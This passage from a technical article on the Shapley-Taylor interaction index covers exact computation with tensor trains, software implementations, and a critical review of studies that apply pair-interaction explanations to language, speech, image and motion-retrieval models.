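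The correction in step 4 removes the tree model's systematic error but adds random error. For Shapley interactions of order k, the paper gives an upper bound on the correction's variance that grows as nᵏ⁻¹/m, where m is the number of sampled subsets. It advises making the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when m is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In its experiments with medium-sized problems, the second condition required more than 10,000 evaluations. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved pair terms for up to 90 features if the budget was large, but worsened triple terms when there were more than 30 features. The same calculation with the Shapley-Taylor weights also gives a variance for pair terms that grows in proportion to n, so the advice for pairs should also apply to the Shapley-Taylor index.

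When the budget was small or there were more than 1,000 features, the tree model gave better estimates with 2,000 trees of depth 3 than with the default of 100 trees of depth 6.

### Exact computation with tensor trains

Exact computation without listing every subset is also possible for some functions that are not trees. Hasegawa and Okada (2025) proved this in *Interaction Tensor SHAP* for functions in the form of a tensor train, which stores the 2ⁿ values of F as a chain of small matrices. Each feature has two matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. To find F(S), we take the first kind for each feature in S and the second kind for every other feature, then multiply them in order. The first matrix in the chain is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a number. The rank of the train is the width of its widest matrix.

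This form helps because the pair term can be written as an integral that averages the second mixed partial derivative of Owen's multilinear extension along the diagonal, with weight 2(1 − p). On the diagonal, every feature is present with probability p, and the expected output is again a product of n matrices, each equal to p times the feature's "present" matrix plus 1 − p times its "absent" matrix. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ replaces the matrix for each of those two features with the difference between its present and absent matrices, so one product of n matrices gives the derivative at any chosen p. The derivative is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 2, so Gauss–Legendre integration gives the exact integral from about n/2 values of p. For 30 features, each pair term takes 15 such products instead of a billion evaluations.

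Hasegawa and Okada take a different approach and write the index's weights as a tensor train as well. One formula in their argument gives zero weight to every subset that contains a feature outside the pair. This can't be right, because F(N) has a nonzero weight in every pair term. However, the integral confirms their conclusion that the computation takes polynomial time. They also show that, with enough parallel processors, the time for each term grows only as the square of log n.

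The result requires both the model and the distribution of the background data to be tensor trains of manageable rank. The rank depends on the function. A sum of separate effects has rank 2, and a majority vote of 13 features has rank 7, even though it contains interactions among all 13. An arbitrary function of 30 features can have rank 32,768, and then the train is no shorter than a list of all the function's values. The rank also depends on the order of the features. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₁₁x₁₂ has rank 3 in this order, but rank 6 if the first member of every pair comes before all the second members.

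Neural networks and forests don't normally come in this form, and Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge that converting a model may be the bottleneck. They suggest approximate conversion methods, but the index would then be exact only for the approximate model. They also prove that computing the index is #P-hard for general tensor networks, where the matrices need not form a chain. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every such network.

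### Software

Fumagalli and colleagues released their method in shapiq, an open-source Python library that extends the SHAP package. The library's SHAP-IQ estimator handles any index whose terms are weighted averages of mixed differences, which includes the Shapley-Taylor pair terms. Its SVARM-IQ estimator covers the same class of indices and reduces random error by sampling separately from groups of subsets. The ProxySHAP researchers used shapiq in their experiments and published their own code, including a fast C++ version of the leaf formula.

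Software may offer several indices under similar names, so the Shapley-Taylor index and the order of explanation are best selected explicitly. The worked example is a quick test, because its pair terms at order 2 should be 5, 1 and 2. If the program returns 6, 2 and 3, it has computed the Shapley interaction index or Faith-Shap instead.

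## What the index has shown about trained models

The properties of the index follow from its definition, but they don't establish whether its pair terms match anything recognisable in a trained model. Dhamdhere and colleagues began to explore this with three short experiments.

### The experiments of 2020

The first model was a convolutional network that scored the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the index for 100 test sentences, using zeroed embeddings for absent words, and picked out some word pairs with large interaction terms. They give each term as a fraction of the total change, F(N) − F(∅).

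| Part of the sentence | Pair term | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | negation |
| "both inspiring" | 0.1 | "both" intensifies "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama" | 0.48 | "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| "three excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva" | −0.224 | the interaction has the opposite sign to the main effects |
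| "John Polson and make a terrific effort" | −0.545 | praise in the third person counts for less |

The negation is the most convincing example. A network that only added up the sentiment of separate words would have no interaction here, and we would expect a large positive term if the network treats "won't" as reversing "disappointed". The third and fifth interpretations are guesses. Dhamdhere and colleagues could have tested the third by moving the phrase to the middle of the sentence, but report no such test.

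The second model was a random forest for Boston house prices, trained on 385 houses and tested on 121, with training means in place of absent features. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the forest predicted a price below the average, the main effects were negative and the pair terms positive. Dhamdhere and colleagues think this is because the features are correlated. With a fixed baseline, that explanation can only mean that the forest uses correlated features as alternative signs of the same thing. A simpler possible explanation is that the forest predicts averages of prices in its training data, so it can't go below the lowest of them. If several features each lower the predicted price a lot by themselves, their main effects can add up to more than the total drop, and efficiency then forces the pair terms to have a positive sum.

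The third model, QANet, answers questions by finding a span of words in a passage. Earlier work had examined whether such models ignore important words in the question, but not which words in the passage they match to the question's words. In one example, the index showed an interaction between "percentage" in the question and "percent" in the passage, and in another, between "total touchdowns" in the question and the same words in the passage. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't say how they removed words for this model, although their general description mentions zeroed embeddings and out-of-vocabulary words.

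These experiments show that the index can find pairs that make sense to a reader, but not how often it does. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the examples because they were interesting, and didn't count the large terms that made no sense. They also didn't compare the index with another method on these models.

### Comparison with human labels

Later in 2020, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu made such a comparison in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* and argued that pair terms are hard to interpret. In their example, a sentiment model classifies "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as negative, but the Shapley-Taylor term for "bad" and "awful" is positive. They consider this the wrong sign for two such negative words.

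Their own method, Archipelago, first detects interacting pairs by squaring the mixed difference in the empty context and in the full one, then averaging the two squares. It then gives each detected set I the score F(I) − F(∅), the change in output when only that set is present. For a pair, this score is the sum of both main effects and the pair's Möbius coefficient, so the pair "bad" and "awful" gets a negative score.

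Both signs are correct because they measure different things. The two words together lower the score, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. Tsang and colleagues explain the model's raw score, so the overlap doesn't come from a probability having to stay between 0 and 1.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify film reviews, and compared several methods' scores with human judgements. People had rated words and phrases from the same reviews on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The table shows the correlation between these ratings and each method's scores, using only the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

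| Method | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 |

The phrase column favours methods that score the phrase as a whole, because people also rated whole phrases. A pair term leaves out the main effects of both words, so for a phrase like "bad, awful", an accurate pair term should differ from the human rating. A fairer test would add the two main effects to the pair term before computing the correlation.

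The single-word correlations are hard to reconcile with the definitions. For one word, Archipelago's score is F({i}) − F(∅), which is also the Shapley-Taylor main effect at order 2 or higher. At order 1, the Shapley-Taylor index is the Shapley value, and so is the Shapley interaction index of a single feature. With exact values and the same baseline, the Shapley-Taylor correlation should equal either Archipelago's 0.745 or the Shapley interaction index's 0.160. It is 0.657, so estimation error or some difference in the set-up must have affected at least some of these correlations.

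Estimation error probably also explains why Shapley-Taylor did little better than guessing in one test by Tsang and colleagues, which checked whether each method could find known interactions among 40 features. The function they used adds up all the features, plus a term that equals 1 when features 1 to 20 are all present and −1 otherwise, and a similar term for features 11 to 30. The score is the chance that a random interacting pair ranks above a random pair that doesn't interact, so guessing gives 0.5. Archipelago scored 1.0 and Shapley-Taylor 0.55.

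The exact index would also score 1.0, because its terms are positive for every interacting pair and zero for all others. But each sampled ordering credits an interaction of 20 features to only one of its 190 pairs. After 20 orderings, most interacting pairs still have an estimate of zero, and the expected score is 0.56. In another of their functions, the first term equals 1 when features 1 to 20 are all absent. Each ordering then credits 19 of the 190 pairs. The expected score after 20 orderings rises to 0.77, and Tsang and colleagues report 0.78. A correct index would give both results when estimated from far too few samples.

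The two functions also suit Archipelago because its detector uses only the empty and full contexts, and every interaction in these functions appears in one of those contexts.

### Top word pairs under three indices

Tsai and colleagues compared Faith-Shap with the two older indices on another BERT model, which estimated the probability that a film review was positive. They used the first two sentences of each review and treated a word as absent by deleting it from the text. They listed the largest terms of each index for five reviews, and the table shows the pair with the largest Faith-Shap term in each.

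| Word pair | Predicted probability | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, forgot | 0.992 | 0.818 | 1.077 | 1.166 |
| only, good | 0.012 | −0.243 | −0.450 | −0.280 |
| headache, instead | 0.026 | 0.252 | 0.268 | 0.333 |
| appalling, waste | 0.002 | 0.257 | 0.298 | 0.293 |
| blown, away | 0.994 | 0.293 | 0.345 | 0.318 |

Each of these pairs also has the largest Shapley-Taylor term in its review. The same pairs rank first under the Shapley interaction index in every review but the fourth, where "tried" and "watch" rank first. Because the two indices weight contexts differently, their agreement suggests that these pairs interact in both small and large contexts. The term for "never" and "forgot" can exceed 1, at 1.077, because a mixed difference of four probabilities can be as large as 2. Negative terms elsewhere in the explanation offset it.

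According to Faith-Shap, "never" and "forgot" each lower the predicted probability, but together they raise it. "Headache" and "instead" are both negative and their effects overlap, so their pair term is positive, as it was for "bad" and "awful".

The indices agree less further down the lists. In the review with "blown away", Shapley-Taylor gives the pair "time" and "still" a score of −0.145, but the pair isn't on Faith-Shap's list. Faith-Shap's shorter lists of strong pairs may be due as much to the penalty in its regression, which shrinks small terms towards zero, as to the index itself.

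Tsai and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians often gave high values to punctuation and to self-interactions. In the review with "only good", the method's largest term was 19.4, for the interaction of a full stop with itself.

### Models that follow known rules

Human ratings and plausible word pairs can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because a model may work in a way people wouldn't expect. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) avoided this problem by training small networks to distinguish valid strings in artificial languages from strings with a minimal error. In one language the first two symbols are always identical and the rest are random, and in another the strings are correctly nested brackets of two kinds. The researchers trained each network until it classified every training and test string correctly,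 which is strong evidence that it had learned the rule.

A good method should then give the highest interaction to symbols that the rule connects. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and averaged the relative rank of the correct partner, so a perfect method scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. They tested seven methods, including Shapley-Taylor, the Shapley interaction index, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians. They combined these with several ways of removing a symbol, such as substituting a zero vector, a fixed replacement for that symbol, or random symbols drawn from the data.

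Performance varied widely. Some combinations recovered the rules, but success on the artificial languages did not reliably carry over to a language model that judged whether English sentences were grammatical.

The way symbols are removed matters a great deal here. Suppose a perfect recogniser outputs 1 if the first two symbols match and 0 otherwise. For a string that begins with "aa", the pair term of these symbols is 2 with "bb" as the baseline, 1 with "bc" and 0 with "ab", although the rule is the same each time. A zero vector is not a symbol of the language, so the rule doesn't determine what a trained network will do with it.

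### Language, speech and images

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) averaged interactions over many inputs to look for patterns in language models, a speech model and image classifiers. A revised version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), dropped the image experiments and reversed one of the main findings.

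Both papers call their measure the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, or STII, but it is a different quantity. For features i and j it is

‖F(N) − F(N∖i) − F(N∖j) + F(N∖ij)‖ / ‖F(N)‖.

The numerator is the size of one mixed difference, in the context of all the other features. A language model outputs a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), so the mixed difference is a list of numbers, and the norm ‖·‖ measures its overall size. Dividing by the norm of the full output makes the values comparable across inputs.

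In the worked example from the earlier sections, the full output is 11 and the three pairs have mixed differences of 9, 5 and 6 in the full context. The measure divides these by the full output to give 0.82, 0.45 and 0.55, while the Shapley-Taylor terms are 5, 1 and 2. For a majority vote of 13 features, the measure gives zero for every pair, because removing two features from the full set never changes the result. The Shapley-Taylor index also uses the full context, but for 20 tokens this context has only 1/190 of a pair's weight.

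The measure is never negative, so it can't distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that overlap. It also doesn't average over orderings, and its values don't add up to the output, so it doesn't split a Shapley value into parts. Singhvi and colleagues' 2025 paper makes this last point less clear by keeping the formula but describing its terms as Shapley values estimated from sampled orderings. Taken literally, their definition makes the denominator zero. The formula makes sense if its terms are outputs after removing features, which fits their statement that they scale by the sequence with nothing removed. Even if they averaged over orderings at some stage, taking the norm would discard the sign.

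The results still indicate how strongly inputs interact when nearly everything else is present. The text models were GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the pair was farther from the token being predicted. The researchers accounted for both distances in later comparisons.

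For the first comparison, the researchers counted the grammatical links between two words in a sentence's parse and correlated this number with the interaction. In 2024, Singhvi and colleagues found a stronger correlation in BERT than in GPT-2 and concluded that BERT relied more on syntax. In the 2025 study, GPT-2 had the more consistent correlations, between −0.05 and −0.09, while BERT's ranged from −0.09 to 0.04. The paper's introduction calls the GPT-2 correlation strong, but a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. The later study cut the sentences to 20 tokens instead of 50 and described a different way of computing the measure, and either change might have caused the reversal. The syntax result therefore deserves little weight until someone repeats it with the actual index.

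The finding on idioms looks more reliable. In the 2025 paper, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more strongly than other pairs the same distance apart, in both models. The interaction was stronger for idioms such as "close call", whose words change their meaning, than for common phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep it. The words in both types of phrase often appear together, so frequency can't easily explain the difference. But the measure has no sign, so we can't tell whether the words of an idiom reinforce each other's effect on the prediction or duplicate it.

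An appendix to the 2024 paper reports the opposite pattern inside words. In a multilingual model, two tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general, in English, German and Turkish. The researchers suggest that the model can predict a missing piece of a word from the rest of it, so removing that piece changes little.

Singhvi and colleagues studied wav2vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, using about 20 minutes of English recordings. They removed sound by replacing it with silence, and measured interactions between consecutive slices of sound near the boundary between two speech sounds. Interactions were stronger between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. This matches phonetics, because surrounding consonants affect how a vowel sounds, while listeners can often identify a consonant on its own. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the "y"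 sound in "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours, though there were exceptions, including an unusually high value for "g".

In image experiments that appear only in the 2024 paper, Singhvi and colleagues explained 100 images from each of two data sets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They replaced removed pixels with the mean colour. Pixels on the edge of an object interacted least with their immediate neighbours. Among nearby pixels, they interacted most with those inside the object. The researchers suggest that a changed pixel near an edge blends into it, but they did not test this explanation.

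The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations in small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models may not show the same patterns.

### Training a model on pair terms

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Alignment*, used the index to improve a model rather than to explain one. The model takes a written description and finds the matching recording of a human movement, or does the reverse. Most earlier systems compare the whole text with the whole movement, but Chen and colleagues wanted theirs to learn which words go with which joints, and when.

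The words and the pieces of movement are the features of a single game, where F(S) is the similarity score the model computes from the features in S. The pair term of a word and a piece of movement then measures how much more the two add to the score together than separately. This is the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index itself, including the average over orderings.

Computing these terms at every step of training would take too long. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate them from sampled orderings and train a small network to predict the result:

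1. For each piece of movement, convert its pair terms with all the words into positive shares that sum to 1. Do the same for each word and all the pieces of movement.
2. Train the small network to reproduce these shares.
3. Add the mismatch between the two sets of shares to the main model's training loss.

Because of the first step, the network learns how the terms compare but not their absolute size. A pair with a negative term still gets a small positive share.

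On HumanML3D, a collection of 14,616 movements, the correct movement was among the top ten results for 48.2% of descriptions, compared with 43.4% for the best earlier system. On the smaller KIT-ML collection, the figures were 57.9% and 54.1%. Retrieving descriptions from movements also improved, by 2.3 and 2.6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also varied the weight of the loss based on pair terms. The table shows how often the correct movement was in the top ten.

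| Weight of the pair-term loss | HumanML3D | KIT-ML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.1% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 45.5% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 52.2% |

Without the loss, the result on HumanML3D falls by 9 points, to below the best earlier system. Tripling the weight removes nearly all of the gain, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Removing a different loss, which keeps the model's coarse and fine comparisons consistent, also reduces the result, to 32.4%. The tables give one figure per setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs.

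The experiment is good evidence that teaching the model about individual words and movements helps. It is much weaker evidence for the Shapley-Taylor index, because Chen and colleagues only compared training with a loss based on the index to training without such a loss. The Shapley interaction index, or a single mixed difference in the full context, would be easy to substitute and might work as well.

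### How to read a published pair term

The work of Singhvi and colleagues shows that an index's name doesn't guarantee that its formula was used. The Shapley-Taylor formula should keep the sign, average over contexts, and give the empty context a weight of 2/n at order 2. If a paper lists every main effect and pair term, the reader can add them up and compare the total with F(N) − F(∅). A mismatch rules out an exact Shapley-Taylor explanation, but a match doesn't confirm one because Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values also add up to F(N) − F(∅).

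The baseline matters just as much, since it defines what it means for a feature to be absent. For text alone, the studies above represented absent words with zeroed embeddings, underscores, padding tokens or deletion. Deletion moves the remaining words closer together, so a pair term may include the effect of giving them new neighbours. Zeroed embeddings keep the remaining words in position but give the model an input that may never have occurred in training.

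The output scale can create interactions or hide them. All five reviews from Tsai and colleagues have predicted probabilities below 0.03 or above 0.99. Part of the positive term for "appalling" and "waste" could therefore come from the scale. Terms given as fractions of the total change, as in the first experiments, also need to be checked against the size of that change, because even a small interaction becomes a large fraction if F(N) is close to F(∅).

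Published interaction terms are often estimates. Tsai and colleagues report the Faith-Shap term for "headache" and "instead" as 0.396 in their main text and 0.252 in their appendix, although they describe the same settings in both places, including 4,000 samples. A paper should therefore give the number of model evaluations and some measure of error. If it doesn't, a reader with access to the model can run the estimator twice with different random samples and ignore any ranking of pairs that changes between runs.
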